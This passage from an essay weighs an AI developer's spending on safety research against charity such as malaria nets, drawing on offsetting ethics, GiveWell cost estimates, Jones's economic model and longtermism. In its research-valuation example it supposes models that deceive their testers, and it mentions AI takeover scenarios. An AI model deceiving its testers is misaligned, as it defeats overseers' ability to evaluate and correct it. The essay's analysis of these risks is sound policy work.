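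Compensating the people who lost out seems fair, but it is less clear that the developer should pay, since in this example most of the gains went to other workers. Taxes could draw on those gains, unlike a fund paid for by the developer. A developer has a stronger duty to compensate people it harmed through carelessness, for example by releasing a model after skipping a test.

Some of the displaced workers will also be well off by global standards. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, describes Jennifer, who drives for pleasure through a wealthy neighbourhood in a car that emits a mildly carcinogenic gas. She raises each resident's risk of cancer by about 0.01 per cent. She could spend $1,000 to remove the gas or give the money to a malaria charity. Berkey thinks Jennifer has wronged the residents and owes them an apology, but should help the poor because the residents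 still have more than a fair share of society's advantages. By the same reasoning, a developer should hesitate before spending millions to retrain well-paid American programmers. The argument doesn't weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe, which would kill the poor along with everyone else.

The claim to shared data resembles Pogge's proposed global resources dividend, under which those who use or sell natural resources would pay part of the value to the poor. AI developers also draw on a shared resource, the writing and pictures other people produced. Unlike oil, a book remains after a company uses it, so its author may have lost nothing. The author could fairly reply that the company still made money from her work and should share that money.

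Nobody knows how to measure each person's contribution to the training data. If Anthropic divided 5% of its shares equally among eight billion people at a valuation of $1 trillion, each person would get about $6. If it paid people according to how much of their writing it had used, the money would go mainly to rich countries, because people without internet access have contributed very little text. Compensation for data is therefore a poor substitute for aid. Whether a developer owes compensation or aid, it can pay in shares, with little effect on the chips and staff available for safety research.

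### Whether lives saved can offset risk

A developer might admit that it endangers people and argue that its donations make up for it. If its models cause a thousand expected deaths and the bed nets it pays for prevent two thousand, the world seems better off. Philosophers have discussed this kind of offsetting, mostly in the case of people who fly and then pay to have trees planted.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson distinguish four kinds of offset according to whom they help and how. (Askell later joined Anthropic.) In their example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot.

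| Kind of offset | What Hiroki does | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevention | Catches the brick before it lands | Fixes a dangerous model before releasing it |
| Compensation | Pays Gemma's hospital bill | Pays people whom its model has harmed |
| Non-compensatory, on-target | Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Protects different people from other companies' AI |
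| Non-compensatory, off-target | Gives to UNICEF | Buys bed nets |

John and colleagues conclude that only catching the brick can make dropping it permissible. They also describe Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries. Marvin plainly acts wrongly, even though his spending prevents at least as many deaths as the fire caused.

An AI developer, unlike an arsonist, makes something useful and hopes that nobody gets hurt. *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (Barry and Cullity, 2021) has milder examples that are closer to this case. A man goes boating and releases enough toxin to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream, but he also runs an extractor that removes the same amount. That seems fine, because the townspeople are in no more danger than if he had stayed at home. If he runs the extractor in a different river,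 above a different town, the first town has a good complaint. Donating bed nets to offset AI risk is like running the extractor in the other river, because it helps people other than those the developer endangers.

Barry and Cullity also refuse to count anything the boatman had to do anyway, such as removing toxin the town had already paid him to remove. OpenAI therefore can't offset the risk from its models with the OpenAI Foundation's grants, because the Foundation already has to use its assets for charitable purposes.

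#### When the same people face the risk

AI differs from the two rivers in a way that helps the developer's case, because an AI catastrophe could kill anyone, including the children who sleep under the bed nets the developer funds. Suppose the developer raises everyone's chance of death by one in a thousand, and a net lowers one child's chance by one in a hundred. That child is safer on balance, and her parents might well accept the exchange. But most people in the world would bear the risk without getting a net.

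A developer also couldn't realistically offset even a small risk of human extinction by donating to malaria charities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. At $5,000 a life, a common upper estimate for malaria charities, preventing that many deaths would cost $40 billion, less than the lower valuation of the stake that Anthropic has promised its fund. But malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year, so the developer would have to prevent every malaria death for more than 13 years.

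Better defences against engineered disease look more promising as an offset, because they could protect everyone whom the developer endangers. If they lowered each person's risk by as much as the developer had raised it, nobody's prospects would be worse. John and colleagues reject even this offset. In their example, a mercenary fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians, then throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. They hold that she still acts wrongly, even though the vest reduces each person's risk by as much as her shots increased it.

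This case is horrifying partly because she wants to kill people, which a developer does not. A person who fired a gun into the air at a party and handed out helmets would seem reckless rather than murderous. We would probably still tell him to stop, because his fun isn't worth the danger. A developer would need to show that its product is worth the danger it creates.

#### If the risk is already fixed

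Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, asks how people who will emit greenhouse gases anyway should spend their money. He estimates that spending $6,000 to offset an average American's lifetime emissions would add at most seven years of life, whereas a malaria charity could save one or two lives. Offsetting might still take priority if it repaid the people the emissions harmed, but it almost always helps different people, so Stefánsson concludes that the malaria charity has the better claim to the money.

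In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity reply that someone can change who is harmed without worsening anyone's prospects. Maheshwari argues in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* that meeting even some of our duties to the particular people we endanger can outweigh doing more good elsewhere.

This dispute hardly affects internal safety research, which stops the harm at its source, as a factory filter does. It matters more when a developer pays for safety work that won't make its own models safer. Such work resembles an ordinary donation, and if Stefánsson is right, the developer should weigh it against malaria charities by how much good each does.

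#### Where to draw the line

John and colleagues argue against the common view that a gift can offset a small wrong but not a large one. Wrongs can be arranged in a long row, from a paper cut to mass murder, each only slightly worse than the one before. If a gift can offset one of them, it would be arbitrary to say that no gift, however large, could offset the next. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a big enough gift could offset mass murder. John and colleagues think it more plausible that gifts to other people never offset a wrong.

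The argument may be flawed, since similar reasoning would show that no number of hairs separates a bald man from a hairy one. A boundary can be real even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. But a developer that might kill everyone is far from the paper cut case, wherever the boundary is.

Scott Alexander draws the boundary differently in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He thinks you can offset making the world worse, but not breaking the moral rules that hold a community together. On his view, a power plant could offset a million tons of carbon, but nobody should spit in a stranger's face and then donate to prevent spitting elsewhere. Society has hardly begun to form rules about training dangerous AI, so a developer could claim that the risks it creates can be offset, like the plant's carbon. This seems too generous, since it would let the developer take more risks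 simply because its technology was new.

John and colleagues mention one exception, which would be rare for air travellers but is normal for AI companies: someone may be able to afford the good deed only by doing the harmful one. Anthropic's founders would not have billions of dollars to give if they had not built Claude. Someone who judges acts by their results might approve of building and giving together if the alternative were doing neither. John and colleagues doubt that this is offsetting and suggest that it is a choice of the lesser evil. In that case, the founders should weigh the whole risk against the whole benefit and consider what else they could have done with their talents.

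### When the risk is too great to impose

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and safety research could reduce that to 3%. No town would let a factory run a 3% risk of killing all its residents, however much the factory spent on precautions or gave to the local school. A critic could fairly say that the developer should stop, and that arguing about its budget is a distraction.

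The critic may be right that developers should stop. But people who do what they shouldn't still have duties about how they do it. A drunk driver who refuses to hand over his keys ought at least to drive slowly, because that makes the journey less wrong. A donation to a hospital wouldn't do that. Likewise, a developer that refuses to stop should put safety before giving, though visible precautions may make continuing look acceptable. *Carbon Offsetting* defends a similar position on the climate, that people should offset their emissions but would do better to avoid them.

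Some developers answer that if they stopped, less careful companies would build the same systems. Barry and Cullity also discuss a case like this, in which a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip that would have poisoned the river, and then makes the trip himself. The town is in no more danger than before, but Barry and Cullity deny that stopping Ned entitles the man to take Ned's place. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, agrees in cases where nobody could boat safely, because the man would be using Ned's bad intentions to excuse a trip for his own benefit.

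Berkey accepts that other people's bad intentions can sometimes justify what would otherwise be wrong, as when someone uses force to stop a murderer. The justification then comes from the interests of the intended victim. A developer would have to show that it builds dangerous models for the sake of the people it endangers, which is harder to believe when its owners become extremely rich. It would also have to show that another developer held back because it went ahead. Several companies are building frontier models at once, so each may be adding to the danger instead of taking another's place.

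### Friedman and the stakeholder reply

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine* that a company's money belongs to its shareholders. In his view, a manager works for them and should make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. A manager who spends their profits on a social cause is in effect taxing them without having been elected. On this view, an AI developer's shareholders who want to buy bed nets can use their own dividends.

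Friedman's argument against corporate charity also counts against voluntary safety spending. He gave the example of a company misusing money by reducing pollution more than the law required or its own interests justified. On that view, Anthropic may pay for safety research that helps it sell Claude, but not for a test that benefits only strangers, unless the law or ethical custom requires it.

The best reply is that managers can't have a right that the shareholders who employ them lack. A shareholder may not endanger strangers to make money, so she can't complain when a manager refuses to do it for her. This argument defends safety research but not corporate philanthropy, because she has a right not to give to charity. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales added in 2017 that shareholders can easily make their own donations but often can't undo a harm that the company could have prevented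 cheaply. An Anthropic shareholder, for example, can give to a malaria charity but can't test an unreleased model.

Anthropic also told shareholders in its prospectus that it had a public purpose and that they should not expect dividends in the foreseeable future, the L.A. Times reported. Friedman accepted that people could set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its managers would then have aims other than profit. A public benefit corporation falls between that kind of corporation and an ordinary business. Its investors can hardly object to all spending on the public, but they could reasonably object to a gift much larger than the company had led them to expect.

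R. Edward Freeman, who popularized stakeholder theory in the 1980s, held that managers should consider everyone who can affect the company or be affected by it. Almost everyone alive has a stake in a company whose product might cause a catastrophe. The usual objection to stakeholder theory, that managers can't be held accountable if they must answer to everyone, is therefore especially serious for an AI developer. With a rule against exposing anyone to undue risk, managers would at least know which interests come first.

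Freeman's stakeholder theory gives more support to spending on safety than to charity such as malaria bed nets. People whom an AI system might injure are stakeholders because of what the company does to them, and so are the workers it displaces and perhaps the writers whose books it used. A child with malaria has no such connection to the company. A board that followed the theory would pay for safety first and might then help displaced workers, but it would leave bed nets to founders and shareholders giving from their own wealth.

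## Comparing the value of the next dollar

Charity evaluators have spent years estimating how many deaths a dollar of aid prevents. The same figure for safety research is mostly guesswork, but we can work out how high it would have to be for safety research to save more people than aid.

### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends four programmes above all others. The costs below come from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) and are averages for grants it directed from 2022 to 2024.

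| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 per child per season | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Saving a life costs far more than a net because most children who sleep under one would have survived without it. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) illustrates the calculation with malaria medicine in Nigeria. A monthly round of the medicine costs $1.37 and the average child gets 4.4 rounds, so treating a child costs about $6. Some 70% of malaria deaths occur in the season when children take the medicine, and it prevents 46% of those, or roughly a third of the year's total. GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs $3,000, which means treating about 500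 children. That is consistent with about six in every 1,000 children dying of malaria that year without the medicine. GiveWell also adjusts for the chance that its money displaces government funding.

Good trials support the medical part of this sum. Other parts rest on judgement, and GiveWell (2026) calls its own cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

GiveWell's latest annual results cannot be used to check the table. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 year and expects the programmes to save 86,000 lives. Dividing the two gives almost exactly $5,000 per life, but this is a coincidence, because the 86,000 covers only grants meant mainly to reduce deaths, while the $427 million also paid for other things.

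A developer also needs to know the cost of saving the next life, which is usually higher than the average. GiveWell (2021), in a guide to its methods that it has since updated, imagines a charity that can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each. It can spend another $2 million where there is less malaria, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been raised pays $8,000.

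GiveWell's grants show the same pattern. GiveWell compares the good each grant does per dollar with the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. In 2025, it generally considered grants that did at least eight times as much good per dollar as cash, and it estimated the average at 16 times. A grant at that minimum therefore did half as much good per dollar as the average grant. GiveWell has since lowered the minimum to six times.

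Coefficient Giving also lowered its bar for funding. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says it would now fund health work that saves a year of healthy life for $100. If a child whose life is saved gains 60 healthy years, that is $6,000 per life. So $5,000 per life is a fair round number for recent giving, but probably a little low for the next billion dollars, which would roughly double what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026.

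### What the aid cuts changed

The averages in the table describe grants GiveWell approved before the American government cut foreign aid in early 2025. According to GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), the United States had provided about $12 billion a year in health aid, a fifth of the world's total, and roughly half of that American aid could disappear.

Cuts on that scale should make lives cheaper to save, because good programmes that a government used to pay for now need a donor. *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* (Childs, 2026) describes one such grant. A medical charity in northern Cameroon had gone from staffing 14 health centres in one area to staffing four and a hospital, and GiveWell gave it $1.9 million to replace the American money for a year. GiveWell's researchers had thought the charity's figures for child deaths looked implausibly high.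 They couldn't send independent researchers into a conflict zone, so they relied partly on a hospital director, who told them that the charity's departure would be a catastrophe.

Bargains like this were hard to find. The American aid agency, USAID, had also paid for many of the systems that count patients, so the cuts removed some of the evidence needed to measure their effects. GiveWell's malaria team paused work on net campaigns that might have reached two million young children so that it could respond to worse funding gaps elsewhere, but many of those gaps never opened that year because the American money came back. GiveWell made 25 grants in 2025 in direct response to the cuts, worth about $53 million in total, which is less than 1% of the $6 billion a year it expected to disappear.

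Nobody knows how many people the cuts to USAID have killed. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) estimates that reduced spending caused between 500,000 and a million deaths. *How many people are dying as a result of USAID's demise?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) rejects the claim by Elon Musk, who helped to close the agency, that nobody has died, because mothers in Malawi died after the ambulance service for their villages stopped. It also rejects a *Lancet* study's projection of 14 million deaths by 2030, because the study assumes that the US government would end everything USAID had funded, and much of it survived.

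The need has grown, but the money available to GiveWell has grown faster. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to fund everything above it, and that it lowered the bar because it expected more money. For a donor who follows GiveWell's advice, saving one more life probably costs more now than it did before the cuts.

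### The break-even point

Suppose a developer has a budget *B*, aid costs *C* for each life saved, and an AI catastrophe would kill *N* people. If safety research lowers the probability of the catastrophe by *Δ*, it saves more people than aid does when

*Δ* × *N* > *B* ÷ *C*

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion of aid saves 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the same money spent on safety research saves more lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.0024 percentage points, or one in 41,000.

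Additionality matters for *Δ* as it does for grants: if a rival would have made the same discovery a month later, the developer has bought the world only one month. Some research also makes models more capable, which could bring the danger closer. A simple way to allow for both is

*Δ* = *a* × (*g* − *k*)

Here *g* is the fall in risk from the safety findings, *k* is the rise in risk from faster capability progress, and *a* is the share of the work that nobody else would have done. If *k* is larger than *g*, the project increases risk overall, and a bigger budget increases it further. The table shows how large *g* must be for $1 billion of research to match aid.

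| Assumption | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Base case | 0.0024 |
| Aid costs $3,500 a life | 0.0035 |
| Aid costs $10,000 a life | 0.0012 |
| A saved child gains 1.5 times as many years as the average person would lose | 0.0037 |
| Rivals would have done half of the research anyway | 0.0049 |
| Faster capability progress cancels half of the benefit | 0.0049 |
| Rivals would have done nine-tenths of it anyway | 0.024 |
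| The catastrophe would kill one person in ten | 0.024 |
| Rivals would have done nine-tenths, and capability progress cancels half of the rest | 0.049 |

The price of aid affects this comparison much less than assumptions about what rivals would have done. Doubling the price halves the result, while plausible disagreements about rivals change it tenfold. This strengthens the case for a developer to fund the work that only it can do.

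Whether a 0.0024-point reduction in risk is a demanding requirement depends on how large the risk is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

| Total risk of catastrophe | Share of it that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% |
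| 1% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 24% |

For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a billion dollars of safety research has to remove only one part in 4,000 of that risk to do as much good as bed nets, which seems easy. If they put the risk at one in 10,000, the same money would have to remove a quarter of it, so bed nets are probably the better choice.

### Guessing what research achieves

Researchers can't run a trial to count the catastrophes that a research programme prevented. In other fields, grantmakers who fund projects that will probably fail estimate the value of those projects in steps. Coefficient Giving's example is a cheap scanner for lead in paint. Regulators must validate the scanner, then use it in countries with a lead problem, then get the lead out of the market. Coefficient Giving multiplies its best guesses for the three steps and expects a $350,000 grant to save about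 23,000 years of healthy life, or one year for every $15.

In principle, the same method works for safety research. Suppose a $100 million programme has a 10% chance of finding a way to stop models from deceiving their testers. There is a 50% chance that developers would adopt the technique, a 25% chance that nobody else would have found it in time, and a 1% chance that this kind of deception would otherwise have led to catastrophe. Multiplying these probabilities gives a fall in risk of 0.0125 percentage points. To match $100 million spent on nets, the programme would need to reduce risk by only 0.00024 percentage points, so it would do about 50 times as much good.

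But if each of the four guesses is three times too high, their product is 81 times too high, and the next dollar does more good spent on nets. A threefold error would be unsurprising in a guess about deceptive AI. Donors also tend to pick the projects with the most impressive estimates, which are often overestimates. The estimate for the lead scanner is open to the same errors, but within a few years somebody can check whether regulators are using the scanner.

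### Jones on what society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a whole society should give up to reduce the risk from AI. He does not try to value particular projects.

His model has a typical person who each year either consumes income or spends it on reducing the chance of extinction. The person should keep spending until one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra safety it could buy:

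*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

On the left is the satisfaction from a little more consumption, *c*. On the right, −*δ*′(*x*) is the fall in risk from a little more safety spending, *x*. The model multiplies this by the value of the person's future life, *V*, which *β* discounts because it lies ahead. Jones rearranges the condition into a more convenient form:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

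The share of income that goes to safety is *s*. The risk is *δ*, and *η* is its elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, is *v*. American regulators value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180. Jones considers 1% reasonable for *δ* and 0.01 cautious for *η*. Multiplying *δ*, *η* and *v* gives an *s* of 1.8% of national income.

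The full model adds an estimate of how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years and carries a 1% risk. Spending a whole year's national income would lower that risk to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of its income every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he runs the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, the average optimal spending is 8.1% of income. In a third of the runs, the optimal spending is zero, because the risk is very low or spending hardly reduces it.

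For comparison, Jones notes that the United States lost about 4% of its income limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

#### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8% figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. Income per person in the United States is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Jones himself says that removing the entire 1% risk would be worth $100,000, which is still less than the cost.

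The reason seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The equation values life in units of one year's consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as one. Counting all ten years lowers the baseline answer to zero, and on the same curve society should spend nothing unless the risk is above about 2.4%.

This correction weakens Jones's broad conclusion less than one might expect. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the survey's two medians, the corrected model still recommends spending about 8% of national income a year. His quick estimate falls from 1.8% to about 0.18% a year, which is still about $56 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is probably right, though this depends more on the size of the risk than his paper suggests.

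Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They find that even at a risk of 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But this figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no research programme can guarantee, so the 10% is an upper limit on what safety is worth and is of little use for valuing the next dollar.

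In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari praised Jones for taking on an important question despite a lack of data, and pointed to the "huge uncertainty" about the inputs. The most important input for a developer is how well safety spending works. Nobody has measured this, so Jones chose the values himself.

#### From a national budget to the next billion

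Jones's elasticity can be turned into a rule for the choice between safety and nets. If the world will spend a total of *X* on safety before the danger arrives, one more dollar lowers the risk by *η* × *δ* ÷ *X*. Multiplying by *N* gives the expected lives saved, while a dollar of aid saves 1 ÷ *C*. The two are equal when

*X* = *η* × *δ* × *N* × *C*

With Jones's 0.01 for the elasticity and 1% for the risk, *X* is $4.1 billion. The next dollar does more good in safety research if the world's total spending on it will be lower than that, and more good buying nets if the total will be higher. At the $14 million a week estimated earlier, Anthropic's safety compute alone would pass $4.1 billion in less than six years. But *X* rises to about $20 billion if the risk is 5%, and to about $100 billion if the elasticity is also 0.05, which is far above the field's total.

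Jones's curve gives a very different result from his elasticity. On the curve, removing half of the removable risk takes a year of American income, about $31 trillion, so the first billion dollars lowers the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points. The reduction would have to be around 200 times larger to beat nets. The curve is a poor guide to small budgets because it makes the first billion dollars hardly more useful than the thousandth billion, whereas researchers presumably try their best ideas first. Still, anyone who believes that safety requires spending on the scale of a national economy, with no cheap early gains, should doubt that one company's billion will reduce the risk much.

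### Why a company's sum is different

Jones's model estimates the best level of spending for society, not for a single developer. One per cent of American income is $310 billion a year, about seven times Anthropic's annual revenue at its 2026 rate.

Society and a developer also differ in what they give up to fund safety research. Society would otherwise consume the money, so Jones compares safety with goods such as cars and restaurant meals, and values a life at up to $10 million. A developer choosing between safety research and malaria nets could save a life for every $5,000 spent on nets, so its research has to meet a standard up to 2,000 times stricter. Research that saves one expected life per million dollars would be an excellent use of taxes, but a developer could save about 200 lives by spending the same million on nets.

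A developer pays the full cost of its research, but nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because it expects the race to continue whatever it does. If one company slows down alone, the *a* in the earlier formula may be small. A government would avoid that problem if it made every company slow down, or if it taxed chips to pay for safety research, as Jones suggests.

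So one can consistently think that the world spends far too little on AI safety and that a particular founder should buy bed nets. Conversely, a company that can do safety research nobody else can might be right to fund it even if the world already spends enough on safety overall.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Everything so far has counted only people alive now. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that our choices matter most for their effects on the far future, because nearly everyone who will ever live hasn't been born.

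"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes, cautiously in its view, that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, that is less than half of the break-even figure, since it would save an expected 82,000 lives and the same spending on bed nets would save 200,000. But even the paper's most restricted estimate puts the number of future people at 100 trillion, and raising the chance that they will exist by 0.001 percentage points is worth an expected one billion lives. On that estimate, spending on safety research is worth 5,000 times as much as spending on nets.

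Giving some weight to future generations modestly increases the spending that Jones's model recommends. In one version, adding a single future generation as large as the present one raises the recommended spending from 15.8% of income to 29.5%. When all ten years are charged, the same addition raises it from zero to about 5%.

According to Broome, preventing extinction could do good even though we don't owe it to future generations as a matter of justice. Some critics deny that the loss of future generations would be bad at all, because people who never exist lose nothing. This view fits the common belief that people don't wrong the children they decide not to have. It also implies, awkwardly, that the end of humanity would be bad only because of the deaths of those alive at the time.

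The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but disputes the arithmetic. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, including this one, humanity can expect about nine more centuries. Even a safety programme that eliminated this century's risk would raise that only to ten, because the risks in later centuries would remain. If each century holds about as many lives as there are people now, counting the future makes safety research about ten times as valuable, which is far short of 5,000 to one, and lowers the break-even point to 0.00024 percentage points.

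Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay at 10%. If AI is the most dangerous thing humanity will ever build, and we survive it, the following centuries may be much safer. The huge estimates of safety research's value depend on this claim. It may be true, but it is a forecast about thousands of years, and a developer who relied on it to choose safety research over philanthropy would give up the chance to save children's lives today.

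Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that the argument implies we should reduce the risk of catastrophe even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, which no democratic government could do. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and think it already justifies far more spending to prevent catastrophes than governments now do. That is good advice for a government, which can assign a high dollar value to its citizens' lives. It is less help to a developer choosing between safety research and bed nets, because the benefits of nets also far exceed their cost.

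### Tiny chances and doubtful catastrophes

Philosophers use a story called Pascal's mugging to show how vast stakes can distort a decision. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. You don't believe him, but if there is even a one in a few hundred million chance that he is honest, the expected number of lives saved is in the thousands. If a decision rule requires handing over the wallet, the rule is flawed.

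Critics say that spending on AI safety rests on the same trick. If we count only people alive today, this charge is weak, because the break-even chance of one in 41,000 is far larger than the chance of dying on any one car journey, which we still consider high enough to wear a seat belt. But if we also count 100 trillion future people, $1 billion needs to lower the risk by only one part in 500 million to match the nets. No evidence could distinguish an effect that small from zero or slight harm, so this reasoning could justify almost any project labeled as safety work.

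It is better to compare seat belts and safety research by the evidence for each. We know what seat belts do because millions of people have crashed with and without them. The main problem with safety research is that we don't know how likely it is to help, not that the chance is too small.

Other sceptics think the catastrophe itself is unlikely. Some argue that AI could threaten humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness or malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. They add that we already have other reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this argument step by step.

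The last step, which the paper marks as open to debate, is the weakest. Most house fires also involve human failings, and we have good reason to teach people to be careful, but we still install sprinklers. General efforts to make people wiser have a poor record and no deadline. The argument would work if careful companies and good laws were enough to prevent a disaster. A developer that believes they are could reasonably spend less on research into AI takeover and more on its own security and testing.

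A low estimate of the risk is enough for sceptics to prefer nets, even without that argument. If the risk is one in 10,000, then with Jones's elasticity of 0.01, nets become the better buy once the world has spent $41 million on safety, and it passed that total long ago.

### Dividing the money under uncertainty

A developer that can't settle these disputes still has to set a budget. The simplest rule is to give each dollar to the cause where it would do more good. Each extra dollar does less good as a cause receives more money, so the best division is reached when the last dollar given to each cause does the same amount of good. Coefficient Giving applies this rule to its health grants. It raised its support for GiveWell partly to bring the two organisations' bars, the minimum cost-effectiveness each requires of a grant, closer together. When the bars differ, moving money to the organisation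 with the higher bar does more good without increasing total spending.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to divide in blocks of $200 million. Its trustees think there is a 30% chance that the worried view of AI is right. If it is, the first block spent on safety saves an expected 400,000 lives, and each later block saves half as many as the one before, partly because good researchers are scarce. If the sceptics are right, safety spending saves nobody. The cost of saving a life through aid rises slightly with each block.

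| Block of $200 million | Safety, if the worried view is right | Safety, allowing for the 30% | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Second | 200,000 | 60,000 | 38,000 |
| Third | 100,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Fourth | 50,000 | 15,000 | 34,000 |
| Fifth | 25,000 | 7,500 | 32,000 |

The trustees should put the first two blocks into safety, where they would save 120,000 and 60,000 expected lives, each more than any block of aid would save. A third block of safety money would save only 30,000, so the other $600 million should go to aid. This split saves 294,000 expected lives, compared with 232,500 if everything goes to safety and 180,000 if everything goes to aid.

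The numbers are invented, but the division is fairly stable. If the trustees doubled their confidence in the worried view to 60%, they would move only one more block to safety, and if they halved it to 15%, they would move one block back to philanthropy. When returns diminish this fast, two people can differ by a factor of four in their confidence in the worried view and still agree that each cause should get at least $200 million.

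That stability disappears if the trustees count the far future. If they multiply the safety columns by 1,000, even the fifth block of safety money is worth more than the first block of aid, so a 30% chance that the worried view is right is enough to put the whole budget into safety.

#### Giving each view a share

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, developed a policy for this situation called worldview diversification. A funder that finds several moral outlooks plausible sets aside money for each and spends each share to do as much good as possible by that outlook's standards. Trustees who are 30% confident in the worried view might put $300 million into safety and $700 million into aid, however many future people count under that view.

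In the example without future people, this division saves 281,000 expected lives, about 4% fewer than the best one. That is a small loss in exchange for protection against an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 81. But when the stakes on one side are enormous, the division loses an enormous amount if that side is right. A committed longtermist would object that choosing it means not following the argument, which is true but seems wise when the argument depends on numbers that nobody can check.

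The policy does not define what counts as a separate outlook, and Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how much value one adds. One leader sees GiveWell's safer, well-tested grants as modestly valuable diversification alongside riskier bets on policy and research. Another thinks the ordinary comparison of bars already accounts for this.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built online tools that let donors try out such choices. In one, the user enters a budget, a guess at how quickly returns fall in each cause, and an attitude to risk, and the tool suggests a portfolio. In another, the user fills an imaginary parliament with delegates for different moral views and picks the rule they use to reach a decision. The tools can help donors find out which assumption their conclusion depends on, but they can't supply the missing facts about AI.

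Caution about risk can favor either option. A donor who most wants to avoid wasting money should prefer bed nets, since $1 billion of safety research will most likely make no difference to whether humanity survives. One who most wants to avoid the worst outcome should prefer safety research, just as homeowners buy fire insurance they don't expect to use. Trustees who call themselves risk-averse need to decide which of these risks they want to avoid.

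#### When to spend it

The table also assumes that money is worth the same whenever the foundation spends it. Coefficient Giving is spending faster on global health because it expects much more money to arrive in the next few years, partly from assets with very volatile prices. It wants to fund the cheapest opportunities before other donors do. It also thinks that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that health aid is needed less later. Safety research has a more obvious deadline, since findings that come after a catastrophe are too late to prevent it. A foundation unsure how to divide its money between global health and safety research therefore has some reason to give more to both soon and leave less in an endowment.

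## How competition and reputation affect the split

Competition and concern for reputation could each lead an AI developer's managers away from the split they would defend. Precautions can delay the next model, and managers have to worry about rivals overtaking them, whereas a foundation's trustees can divide a budget by expected lives saved without that worry. Precautions also seldom earn the praise that a large gift does.

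### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

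Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

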